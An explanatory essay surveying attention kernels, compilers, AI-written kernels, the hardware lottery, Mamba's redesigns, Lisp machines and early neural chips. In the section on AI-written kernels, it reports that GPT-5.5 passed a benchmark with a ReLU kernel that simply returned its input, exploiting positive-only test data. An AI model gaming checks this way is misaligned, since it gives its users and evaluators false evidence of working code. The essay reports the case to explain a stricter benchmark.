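A compiler can reduce the work of moving to a new chip. XLA, which Google developed, takes a network's operations as a graph, merges neighbouring ones, plans where to keep the data and generates code for TPUs, GPUs or CPUs. A chipmaker that connects its hardware to such a compiler doesn't have to write a kernel by hand for every combination of operations.

But a compiler usually applies rules its programmers thought of in advance. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the fastest kernels often need changes to the algorithm itself, which are beyond most compilers. Merging the three attention kernels is an example. Softmax seems to need all of a token's scores before it can produce any weights, so someone had to find a way round this before the kernels could be merged.

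Triton, a programming language that Tillet, Kung and Cox introduced in 2019, automates more of the details than CUDA does but leaves the algorithm to the programmer. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for a single thread and has to coordinate thousands of threads, whereas a Triton programmer describes what happens to a whole tile of a matrix. The Triton compiler then divides the work among threads and arranges the data in memory. Triton also runs on AMD's GPUs, and LMCache's developers used it to replace the three CUDA-only kernels they needed on those GPUs.

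This convenience has often made programs slower. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200 GPU that ran 2.1 to 2.7 times faster than the Triton version. Six months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) described a kernel that was faster still, by 7.3 percent on average. It was written in Triton TLX, an extension that gives programmers more control over the hardware. The new kernel also used a changed algorithm, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the language. It does show that programmers can now start from Triton and match the best kernels if they manage the chip's special units themselves.

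### FlashAttention

Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention in 2022, five years after the Transformer, the network design that made attention central to language models. FlashAttention computes the same result as the standard method but processes the attention scores in blocks, without writing the full table of scores to DRAM. It was two to four times faster than well-tuned earlier programs.

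Softmax raises a constant to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Programs first subtract the largest score from every score, because the powers could otherwise become too large for the number format. This is difficult for a program that works in blocks, which can't find the largest score until it reaches the last block. FlashAttention instead subtracts the largest score so far and corrects its running totals whenever a larger one appears.

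Suppose that three tokens have scores of 1, 3 and 4 and values of 10, 20 and 30, and that the constant is 2. The first block contains the first two tokens:

```
all at once:   (2×10 + 8×20 + 16×30) / (2 + 8 + 16)  =  660 / 26  =  25.4

first block, largest score 3:
    total = 0.25×10 + 1×20 = 22.5       weights = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
second block, largest score 4, so halve the old totals:
    total = 22.5/2 + 1×30 = 41.25       weights = 1.25/2 + 1 = 1.625
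result:        41.25 / 1.625  =  25.4
```

The method was the same on every chip, but how well it used the hardware depended on the code:

| Version | GPU | Share of peak arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | H100 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | up to 71% |

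New code alone roughly doubled the speed on the A100. Dao divided the work more evenly among the GPU's processors and removed some of the non-matrix arithmetic, which the A100 performs 16 times more slowly than matrix multiplication. If 5 percent of a kernel's operations were of this slower kind, they would take 46 percent of its arithmetic time.

The same program reached only 35 percent of peak speed on the H100. That chip's Hopper design had added a unit for copying data, and matrix circuits that could run while the rest of the processor did other work. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the program to use these units. For a typical size of attention, the H100 spends half as much time on the exponentials in softmax as on the matrix multiplications. The new version therefore has one group of threads calculate exponentials while another uses the matrix circuits,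 and then the groups swap. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations per second to between 620 and 640 trillion.

In the next generation, Blackwell, the B200 doubled the speed of the matrix circuits but not of the exponential unit, so both jobs now took equally long, at 1,024 cycles each for a typical tile. Zadouri and colleagues moved 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. They also skipped most of the corrections to the running totals, making one only if the largest score rises by more than 8. In the example above, their kernel would keep 3 as the reference score and give the last token a weight of 2, for a result of 82.5 / 3.25, which is again 25.4. NVIDIA has since doubled the speed of the exponential unit on the B300, which removes some of the need for this work.

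### How long new circuits wait for code

Ouyang and colleagues count two years between the release of the Hopper GPUs and a version of FlashAttention that suited them. That delay applies only to FlashAttention, an open-source program. NVIDIA's cuDNN and ThunderKittens, a kernel library from Stanford's Hazy Research group, used Hopper's special instructions for attention before that version appeared.

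The first good kernels came sooner for Blackwell. In March 2025, after a few weeks of work with the chip, Hazy Research (2025) released attention kernels for the B200 that ran nearly as fast as cuDNN. Programmers kept finding more speed, though. The paper on FlashAttention-4 appeared a year later and reported a gain of up to 30 percent over one version of cuDNN, whose developers then adopted many of the same techniques. In September 2026, eighteen months after Hazy Research's release, Stashuk and colleagues found a further 7.3 percent on average, but their kernel was 1.5 percent slower in the case that matters most for reading a prompt, where each token can draw only on earlier ones.

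Programmers have to rewrite kernels for new GPUs even when they use CUDA. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, because Blackwell lacks Hopper's matrix instructions. Even within the Blackwell generation, consumer and data-centre GPUs move data to their matrix circuits differently. *MpFA* (2026) describes how attention kernels for the consumer chips have to be redesigned to make full use of the data-centre chips.

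Better tools have made it quicker to try changes to a kernel. Compiling one FlashAttention-3 kernel took 55 seconds. Zadouri and colleagues wrote their version in a language embedded in Python, and it compiles in 2.5 seconds. A programmer who tries 50 changes in a day waits about two minutes for the compiler instead of 46.

### AI-written kernels

Writing kernels looks like a good task for AI, since a computer can check both whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench to measure how well language models do it. In each of its 250 tasks, the model has to replace a piece of PyTorch code with a faster version. The code is a single operation in 100 tasks, a short sequence of operations in another 100, and a complete network in the remaining 50. The score, fast<sub>p</sub>, is the share of tasks for which the new code gives the right answer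 on random inputs and runs more than p times as fast as PyTorch.

In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks, averaged over the three levels. Giving a model error messages and measurements of its own code raised the best scores on the three levels from 12, 36 and 12 percent to 43, 72 and 18 percent.

Later models scored much higher, partly because the test was too easy. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had submitted a ReLU kernel that returned its input. The test used only positive numbers, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the kernel passed and scored a 374-fold speed-up. Their version of the benchmark therefore reruns each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. It also lets PyTorch use the GPU's matrix circuits, which the original comparison did not.

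| Tasks | Best model beats PyTorch, February 2025 | GPT-5.5 beats PyTorch, May 2026, stricter test | GPT-5.5's average speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 12% | 52% | 0.90× |
| Sequences of operations | 36% | 65% | 0.85× |
| Complete networks | 12% | 32% | 0.92× |

GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules and 0.88 times under the new ones. Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch, but faulty kernels also contributed, especially on single operations. Speed also took extra memory in some cases, as 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more than PyTorch did.

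The average understates how useful the kernels are, because an engineer can keep PyTorch's version wherever the new one is slower and still gain on about half of the tasks. The 2026 figures are the best of five attempts, compared with one attempt in 2025, but the models had to write each kernel without running it. The feedback experiment suggests that agents that can test and revise their code should do better, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since May.

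Other researchers have changed the benchmark. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timed each kernel 128 times instead of 10. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn a human expert's design into an efficient kernel, which is closer to how a company might use them.

### Programming OpenAI's Jalapeño

The best-documented use of AI to write kernels for new hardware is on Jalapeño, the inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's engineers used Codex, its coding agent, to bring three open-weight models to high performance within two months, although none of them was in the original production plan. For selected parts of one model, GPT-OSS, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by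 human experts. If those parts took up half of the running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

OpenAI doesn't report how long the experts spent on their versions, and it acknowledges that each new family of models still needs new kernels. Shan and colleagues, who visited the lab, describe hand-tuned kernels of up to 3,000 lines in Gluon, a language that OpenAI built on top of Triton to expose more of the hardware. When Shan's team came to test DeepSeek R1, OpenAI had no kernel for that model's compressed form of attention, so Codex wrote one without help from the company's kernel engineers. At some settings, the chip's throughput more than doubled in under two weeks as the software improved.

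Shan and colleagues conclude from this speed that "the CUDA moat is potentially dead". If AI can write good kernels for any chip in weeks, NVIDIA's software library is worth less, and experiments on a special-purpose machine need less extra programming time. But they also list reasons for caution. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests, and the tests did not use the largest open models. Each test consisted of a single prompt of about 8,000 tokens and a reply of about 1,000.

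### Longer conversations

Coding agents put a very different load on a chip because they send many requests in a row, each repeating the whole conversation so far. Quilici and colleagues built AgentX by recording 393 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and replaying them on different systems. In runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of the requests were longer than 88,000 tokens, while the typical reply was about 400 tokens. Speed then depends heavily on how well the system stores and retrieves key-value caches and moves them between memories and machines, as well as on the kernels.

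AMD's results show that short tests can be misleading. On the day Kimi K3 came out, AMD's MI355X GPU could run the model on short, single requests, but on long conversations the kernels failed so badly that vLLM was unusable on the chip for the first week. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, also lacked a command for copying many blocks of memory at once until version 7.14. This gap slowed every attempt to keep caches in the CPU's memory, and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* points out that a test with short, fixed prompts would never have revealed it.

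Long conversations also expose errors in fast kernels and caches. In one test of SGLang, another open-source serving program, a model had to find 128 facts hidden in a text of 127,500 tokens. It found only 2 because SGLang was putting parts of the cache in the wrong place, and it found all 128 after a repair. A benchmark that measured only speed would have given the faulty version a good score. Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño's answers as accurate as those from NVIDIA's chips, but they tested this on short mathematics problems.

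On the GLM 5.3 model, NVIDIA's chips were up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's when each user received 150 tokens per second. Quilici and colleagues calculate that, at that speed, AMD's chips would have been the more expensive choice even if they had been free, because of the cost of power and data centres. The main problem was software rather than hardware. With ATOM, AMD's own serving program, the same GPUs beat NVIDIA's GB300 on cost at some speeds, but most AI labs avoid ATOM because it lacks features they need. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched NVIDIA's B200 in work per dollar until August 21, 2026, when better software put the B200 ahead.

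As of late August 2026, OpenAI had not published AgentX results for Jalapeño. NVIDIA has published them for its new Vera Rubin system, and reports up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at one demanding setting. OpenAI may well close such a gap quickly, since it controls the chip, the serving software and the models, and has capable AI to program them. AMD, by contrast, has to make its chips work with all the models and programs its customers bring from many sources.

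Jalapeño therefore reduces OpenAI's own dependence on CUDA for inference more than anyone else's, because other companies can't buy the chip. Even OpenAI will still need CUDA for other work. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the maturity of the chip's software a weak point and expects OpenAI to keep training its models on NVIDIA's hardware.

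## How available hardware affects which ideas are tested

Researchers usually judge a new kind of network by training it on the chips they already have. If those chips lack suitable circuits or kernels, the network trains slowly, gets fewer trials and may look worse than it is. Hooker called this problem the hardware lottery: a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

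### The hardware lottery, premise by premise

Hooker observes that to succeed, an idea needs a good algorithm, a machine that runs it well, and software for programming that machine. It fails if any one of these is missing, so the failure doesn't show which one was missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts. Engineers rediscovered some of its principles about a century later, when they had the electronics to show that those principles worked. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which lacked suitable hardware for decades before GPUs.

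The next premise is that most researchers cannot influence chip design, so they favour ideas that run well on existing chips. Chip designers, in turn, prefer to design for models with proven commercial uses, so each group's choices reinforce the other's.

Hooker's last premise is that specialisation makes it more expensive to depart from the mainstream. Accelerators speed up popular operations far more than unusual ones, and by Amdahl's law a network gains little if it spends most of its running time on the unusual ones. *Characterizing the Behavior of Training Mamba-based State Space Models on GPUs* (2025) reports that in the Mamba family of networks, an alternative to the Transformer, matrix multiplication took 62 percent of the time in a Mamba-Transformer hybrid but only 14 percent in a variant for graphs. Making a GPU's matrix circuits four times faster would speed up the hybrid 1.9 times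 and the graph variant 1.1 times, compared with 3.5 times for a network that spent 95 percent of its time on matrix multiplication. On a chip built only for Transformers, most alternatives wouldn't run at all.

This arithmetic shows that specialisation widens the gap in speed. It doesn't show that any of the ideas left behind were good.

### Capsule networks

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) described their experience of working on an unusual design, the capsule network. A unit in an ordinary image-recognition network produces a single number, whereas a capsule produces a small vector or matrix, which can describe whether part of an object is present, and its position and angle. Each capsule sends its output mainly to capsules in the next layer whose other inputs agree with it. The inventors hoped this design would help networks recognise objects from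 new angles.

The capsule version of convolution caused the trouble. Ordinary convolution slides a small set of weights across an image, multiplying and adding at each position. The capsule version replaces the multiplications of single numbers with many small matrix multiplications. CPUs ran this reasonably well, but GPUs and TPUs didn't. Software for those chips relied on a few hand-tuned kernels for standard operations, and none of them suited the capsule operation.

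Barham and Isard found that the easiest and fastest solution in PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow was to assemble the operation from existing kernels. But this copied, rearranged and stored about a hundred times more data than necessary.

Researchers also tried compilers that generate new kernels from a mathematical description. Even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of automatic search produced code that ran at only an eighth of peak performance. In another test, the compiler Tensor Comprehensions took 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat hand-tuned CUDA code. That is a good result for a finished network, but at that rate a researcher who tried 50 versions of one operation would wait about 14 hours.

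Running a complete network raised further problems because each hand-tuned kernel requires its data in a particular order in memory. Compilers such as XLA fixed the order for the operations that took the most computation and inserted extra steps to rearrange the data in between, without optimizing the arrangement for the whole program. This rigidity also made it hard to experiment with number formats, or even with a programming language that refers to a matrix's dimensions by name. In their abstract, Barham and Isard complain that systems researchers were improving the speed of five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

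Capsule networks were slow partly because they lacked optimized code. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) describes custom CUDA programs that ran about four times faster than the standard frameworks. A researcher today could also write such code in Triton or ask a coding agent for it, so this obstacle has shrunk since 2019.

Capsule networks also had a weakness that faster kernels could not fix. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) tested the design's best-known supposed advantage, its robustness. They separately examined five components that distinguish it from an ordinary network and found no overall advantage. Slow hardware doesn't explain this result, because a kernel's speed doesn't change its answers. But slow hardware may have limited how many kinds of capsule researchers tried, so the evidence counts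 more against this design than against capsules in general.

### Changing the idea to fit the chip

Mamba's developers changed their network to suit GPUs. Mamba is a state-space model, which summarises the earlier text in a fixed number of values called the state, whereas a Transformer's key-value cache grows with the text. For each new token, Mamba multiplies the state by a decay factor and adds information from the token. The decay factor depends on the token, so some tokens can clear most of the state while others leave it almost unchanged.

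Mamba computes these updates with a scan, a method for running a chain of dependent steps partly in parallel. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains the drawback: a scan doesn't use the matrix circuits, which supply most of a modern accelerator's arithmetic speed. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, therefore rearranged the calculation. Take a state of one number, a decay factor of one half, and inputs of 8, 4 and 2:

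```
step by step:   8        8/2 + 4 = 8        8/2 + 2 = 6

all at once:    |  1    0    0 |   | 8 |   | 8 |
                | 1/2   1    0 | × | 4 | = | 8 |
                | 1/4  1/2   1 |   | 2 |   | 6 |
```

Both methods give the same answers, but the second is a matrix multiplication. For a text of 16,384 tokens, a single matrix would need 268 million entries, as many as a full table of attention scores. The new version, Mamba-2, instead cuts the text into blocks. With 64 tokens per block, the matrices have about a million entries in total, and the scan only has to pass the state along 256 blocks.

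This required a change to the model itself. In Mamba, the numbers in the state can decay at different rates, so they would need different matrices. Mamba-2 gives a group of them the same decay factor, so one matrix works for the whole group. Dao and Gu acknowledge that this slightly reduces what the layer can express, but the new method ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's optimised scan and allowed a state eight times as large. It became faster than FlashAttention-2 at sequence lengths of about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000.

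Splitting a Mamba layer between GPUs takes two exchanges of data, while splitting a Transformer layer takes one. Communication can already account for 10 to 20 percent of the time in a large training run, so the Mamba-2 layer was designed to need only one exchange.

Mamba-2 trains faster than the original Mamba, but *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mamba-2 performs worse when both have the same inference budget. NVIDIA, Tencent and the developers of Kimi have nevertheless released large models that combine attention with Mamba-2 or similar layers.

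### Mamba-3 on current chips

Mamba-2 uses a GPU's matrix circuits well in training and prefill but hardly at all in decode. For every new token, the chip has to read the whole state from memory but does only about 2.5 operations per byte. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its matrix circuits busy.

Lahoti and colleagues, who include Dao and Gu, used the idle circuits to improve the model. One version of Mamba-3 combines four sets of inputs, instead of one, in each update of the state. The state stays the same size, so the chip reads hardly any more data while doing up to four times as much arithmetic. In their test on an H100, a decode step took 0.179 milliseconds with this version, compared with 0.156 for the ordinary Mamba-3 and 0.203 for Mamba-2. In training, however, the extra arithmetic makes the kernels about half as fast.

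They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the same data and compared their accuracy, in percent. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract facts from a text it has just read:

| Model | Average of general language tests | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3 with extra arithmetic | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |
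| Mamba-3 with attention in one layer out of six | – | 58.5 | 65.9 |

The pure Mamba models did slightly better than the Transformer on general tests but much worse at extracting facts. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to the models' fixed-size state, which has to compress everything they have read. Adding a few attention layers solved the problem, which changing the chip would not have done.

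With 512 tokens of prompt and 512 of output, Mamba-3 and a somewhat smaller Transformer, Llama-3.2-1B, took about the same time. With 16,384 of each, the Transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3. This alternative to the Transformer can therefore compete on current GPUs, although its developers had to rewrite it twice to make good use of them.

### How research shapes hardware

Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, accept that hardware guides research but add that researchers can also influence hardware development. They recommend writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are common, because useful software creates a market for the chips.

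Low-precision arithmetic developed partly through software experiments. Researchers showed that neural networks still work when numbers are stored in fewer bits, and chipmakers then added circuits for these shorter formats. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) gives the example of bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google's TPUs support and that developed together with machine-learning software.

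Hardware has also shaped research on sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. In 2020, Hooker wrote that removing individual weights was a successful technique that chips of the time couldn't exploit, and predicted that the next few generations would. NVIDIA's A100, released that year, can skip zeros, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Researchers who want the extra speed have to remove weights in that pattern instead of choosing each one freely.

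Researchers have also designed hardware for Mamba. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several designs, including LightMamba, FastMamba and SpecMamba, which run on FPGAs, and MARCA, which is an ASIC. These are research projects for inference, so they don't help anyone train a large Mamba model.

This reply to Hooker is most convincing for ideas that can be shown to work on old hardware. A researcher can measure the accuracy of a low-precision or sparse network on an ordinary GPU, even if it runs no faster there. But a new architecture may need expensive training before anyone believes it works, and poor hardware support raises that cost. Hardware is also slow to adapt. Yazdanbakhsh points out that algorithms often change within weeks or months, much faster than anyone can develop a chip.

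Yazdanbakhsh also sees a benefit in the hardware lottery, because it concentrates effort on methods that researchers can pursue immediately. He suggests that it may disadvantage text diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens together instead of producing them one by one. He offers no measurements, and the example is doubtful because working on many tokens together lets a chip use each weight many times per read, which should suit a GPU.

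### Telling a worse idea from a worse fit

To show that hardware held an idea back, someone has to estimate how it would have done on a different machine. Hooker concedes that this is hard. It helps to separate two quantities that together determine how long an idea takes to reach a given accuracy:

```
time = operations needed / (peak arithmetic rate × utilisation)
```

Suppose a new network needs half as many operations as the usual one, but reaches 10 percent utilisation on a GPU where the usual one reaches 50 percent. It will take 2.5 times as long to run. If a better kernel or chip raised its utilisation above 25 percent, it would be faster than the usual network. A network that needed three times as many operations as the usual one would be slower even at full utilisation.

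Lavin (2024) applied this kind of test to image-recognition networks by comparing each network's measured running time with an ideal time, calculated from the amount of arithmetic it requires and the GPU's peak rate. EfficientNet reached only 5 to 8 percent of its ideal speed, while Lavin's own network, ConvFirst, reached 47 to 55 percent with kernels that merge several layers. ConvNeXt's ideal time was longer than ConvFirst's measured time, so better kernels alone could not make ConvNeXt faster than ConvFirst on that GPU. The method ignores limits on memory bandwidth, and it measures speed rather than accuracy.

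Running the same model on different hardware comes closer to a direct test. *HEMERA* (2026), which proposes an accelerator for Mamba-2, reports that a model with 2.8 billion weights reached 16 percent utilisation with the original code on an A100, 46 percent with a better kernel on the same GPU, and 75 percent on the new accelerator. Better software nearly tripled utilisation, and specialised hardware raised it by another factor of 1.6. These percentages compare each chip with its own peak, so they don't show which chip is faster.

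Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the two explanations:

| Comparison | Suggests a worse idea | Suggests an unsuitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same data and model size, ignoring running time | The new idea is less accurate | It is at least as accurate |
| Operations needed for a given accuracy | It needs more | It needs fewer, but utilisation is low |
| Speed after serious work on kernels, or on a chip designed for it | It is still slower | It catches up |
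| Accuracy as models grow | It falls further behind | It keeps pace or pulls ahead |

On this evidence, the original Mamba had a hardware problem in training, which Mamba-2 largely solved, and a separate weakness in extracting facts. Capsule networks ran slowly on accelerators and also did not show the robustness that was supposed to justify them.

All these comparisons require training the unusual network, and the last requires training large models. A training run that costs $10 million at 50 percent utilisation would cost $50 million at 10 percent, and few organisations would spend that on an unproven idea. If researchers abandon the idea after a few slow trials, there may be no data for judging later whether it deserved more testing.

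## Lisp machines, neural chips and chess computers

Several kinds of specialised AI hardware have disappeared, and people usually give one of four reasons: general-purpose chips became fast enough, too few customers wanted the special machines, the software was poor, or the algorithms weren't yet useful. The histories of Lisp machines, the neural chips of the 1990s and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

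### What a Lisp machine built into hardware

Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s, was the main language of AI research until the 1990s. A Lisp variable can hold a number and later a list, so the computer has to check a value's type before using it. Each value therefore carries a tag, a few bits that record its type.

A Lisp machine can check the tags of two numbers, remove them, add the numbers and attach a tag to the result in one instruction, while an ordinary processor needs several. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) describes the 3600 family of machines from Symbolics, a company founded in 1980, mostly by people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In these machines, a number has 32 bits and a two-bit tag, while an address has 28 bits and a six-bit tag. Separate circuits check the tags while the adder is working, so the check takes no extra time.

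A list normally needs two words of memory per element, one for the element and one for the address of the next. The 3600 can store the elements side by side and use two extra bits in each word to mark whether the list continues, which halves the space.

Symbolics specialised its hardware largely to make software experiments cheaper. Programmers could change a program while it was running, and the machine detected errors immediately. According to *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, co-founder Russell Noftsker claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on it as on the alternatives. Engineers could also change the early hardware's instruction set by loading new microcode, the low-level program that defines what each instruction does (Withington, 1991, *The Lisp Machine*).

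### How much speed the special circuits gained

Moon, who worked at Symbolics, compared the company's 3640 with two conventional processors at roughly equal cycle times. On a Lisp program that simplifies logical formulas, the 3640 was 1.75 to 3.9 times as fast as a VAX minicomputer, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX used. It was 2.1 times as fast as Motorola's 68020 microprocessor. On a Fortran program, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640.

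The 68020's time in this comparison is an estimate for a 10-megahertz chip, which Moon got by multiplying a time measured at 16 megahertz by 1.6. Without that adjustment, the 3640's lead shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to 1.3. On the other hand, the 3640 checked every operation, while the other two machines ran with their checks switched off.

Steenkiste and Hennessy, in *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* (1986), measured how much work tags add on a processor without special circuits for them. They ran 11 Lisp programs on a simulation of MIPS-X, a research processor with a small set of simple instructions. Arithmetic and logical instructions made up 36 percent of all instructions, and nearly half of these handled tags. Branches that checked tags made up almost another 5 percent, bringing the share of instructions spent on tags to about 22 percent. By Amdahl's law, hardware that eliminated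 all this work would have made the programs at most 1 / (1 − 0.22), or 1.28, times as fast.

Lisp machines also had circuits for calling functions and reclaiming unused memory, and some of the MIPS-X code skipped checks that a Lisp machine would have made. The full advantage could therefore have been larger than 1.28. But a simple processor with a good compiler had removed much of the original reason for tag hardware.

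### Lisp machines against workstations

By 1987, ordinary workstations were winning some Lisp benchmarks. GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal table from a company designing its own Lisp machine, gives 12.0 seconds for the logic program on a Symbolics 3600, 6.6 on a Sun 3/260 workstation and 3.4 on the newer Sun 4/260. The Explorer II, a Lisp machine from Texas Instruments, took 6.0 seconds. The Sun programs declared every variable's type, which avoided many checks, and GigaMos expected them to run much slower without the declarations. The 3600 was faster than the Sun 3/260 on a program heavy in floating-point arithmetic, taking 4.8 seconds against 69.5.

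Stanford University's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, KSL, published a more realistic test in 1989. It ran two of its own AI programs, BB1 and SOAR, on 22 Lisp systems in normal working conditions. The table gives times in seconds:

| System | Running BB1 | Running SOAR | Compiling BB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI Explorer II Plus (Lisp machine) | 17 | 62 | 76 |
| Sun 4/280 workstation | 34 | 82 | 482 |
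| Compaq 386 personal computer | 47 | 126 | 355 |
| Sun 3/260 workstation | 62 | 154 | 540 |
| Symbolics 3645 (Lisp machine) | 111 | 193 | 257 |

The fastest system overall was one of the two Lisp machines, but the other, the Symbolics 3645, was slower than a personal computer, and KSL could not explain why. Both Lisp machines compiled programs faster than the conventional machines. A researcher who recompiled BB1 ten times a day would have waited 13 minutes on the Explorer II Plus and 80 minutes on the Sun 4/280. KSL warned that once a machine is fast enough, its programming tools, compatibility and cost almost always matter more than its speed.

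### Why Lisp machines disappeared

Lisp machines were expensive. Graylin and colleagues give 1988 prices of $36,000 to $125,000 for the Symbolics 3600 series, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for software development started at $14,000. Lisp-machine makers responded with cheaper products. An IEEE news article that Horton (1988) reprinted on Usenet describes a Texas Instruments board that turned a Macintosh into a Lisp machine for $10,000.

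Only about 7,000 Lisp machines were in use worldwide by 1988, so development costs were spread over few machines. If a single company had made them all, a $10 million chip design would have added over $1,400 to the cost of each. Moon conceded that conventional hardware would always be a couple of years ahead because its larger market paid for faster improvement. Symbolics fell further behind because its next generation was about two years late. Ordinary processors improved by roughly 50 percent a year in this period, enough to erase a 2.25-fold advantage in two years.

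But the Explorer II Plus was the fastest system in KSL's test, and Withington, who worked at Symbolics, maintained in 1991 that Lisp machines could still match or beat the newest workstations. Faster general-purpose chips can't fully explain the collapse of the Lisp machine market if some Lisp machines were still faster when it happened.

Software accounts for much of the rest. Symbolics' own programming tools were excellent, but its machines couldn't run the growing number of programs written for Unix, the operating system most workstations used. Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, recalls in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that the company needed other firms to sell finished applications on its machines and that only ICAD, a design-software company, ever did. He thinks Lisp on ordinary hardware was "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most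 purposes".

Demand also fell because many customers had bought the machines to build expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Some of these worked well, such as one that American Express used on Symbolics machines to help staff detect card fraud. But promoters had promised far more than the technology could deliver, and a backlash set in around 1988, while the US defence research agency DARPA cut its funding. Symbolics' product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988.

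Management made things worse, with long leases on unused buildings and conflicts over the company's purpose. Graylin and colleagues also point out that customers couldn't buy Symbolics' software without its hardware during the critical years. A better-run company might have survived as a software business, but it would still have faced a shrinking market for special-purpose hardware that was only slightly better at Lisp and worse at almost everything else.

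### Neural chips in silicon

There were stronger technical reasons to build special hardware for neural networks than for Lisp. In *Microelectronic Implementations of Connectionist Neural Networks* (1987), Mackie, Graf and colleagues proposed placing arithmetic circuits among the stored data so that numbers would travel shorter distances. The same principle saves energy in modern accelerators. Companies and universities then tried several ways of placing arithmetic close to the data.

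Intel's ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network) appeared in 1989, the same year as the company's 80486 processor, as The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip* notes. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 weights, stored as electric charge. An analog circuit multiplied each input by its weight and produced a current proportional to the result. The currents flowed together on a shared wire, which added them without a digital adder. This let the chip perform 2 billion multiply-and-add steps per second. It cost about $940.

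The chip couldn't train itself, so a connected computer ran examples through it, measured its outputs and adjusted the weights. This training also compensated for small differences between analog circuits, but weights tuned on one chip might therefore work less well on another.

Bell Labs' 1991 ANNA chip did its arithmetic in analog but had digital inputs and outputs. Sackinger, Boser and Jackel describe a board that combined it with a general-purpose signal processor and a megabyte of memory. ANNA could do more than 2,000 multiplications at once, with six-bit weights and three-bit inputs. The Bell Labs team used it to run a network with about 136,000 connections, which recognised 1,000 handwritten digits a second with essentially the same error rate as the full-precision software.

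Adaptive Solutions' CNAPS was digital and much more programmable. The goals listed in *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991) included running every neural network algorithm, as well as the steps before and after the network. Each chip had 64 simple processors that carried out the same instruction on different data. Each processor had a multiplier and 4 kilobytes of memory for weights. Together, the 64 processors could do 1.6 billion multiply-and-add steps per second.

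Siemens took a different digital approach with SYNAPSE-1, a computer built from eight of its MA-16 chips and capable of about 5 billion steps per second. Each MA-16 multiplied four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers in a systolic array. The computer stored its weights in external memory, so it could run larger networks than a chip with fixed storage. A programmer could use SYNAPSE-1 through a C++ library without knowing anything about its circuits, but writing faster programs required detailed knowledge of its processors and memory.

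### Fast chips for very small networks

These chips had high peak speeds, but many held too few weights to use that speed well. In *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems* (1990), Holler compared nine neural chips by dividing each one's multiply-and-add steps per second by the number of weights it stored. ETANN's ratio was about 195,000, meaning it could run its entire network 195,000 times a second. Holler estimated the brain's ratio at about 100 and argued that speech, vision and handwriting needed a similar ratio, because people expect results within about a second.

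Holler called the chips "supersonic slugs" and asked for a machine with a thousand times as many weights as ETANN and half its speed. None of the nine chips had yet proved itself in a real application, and he predicted that neural chips wouldn't become a big business soon. His prediction is more credible because he worked at Intel and was describing the company's own product along with its rivals.

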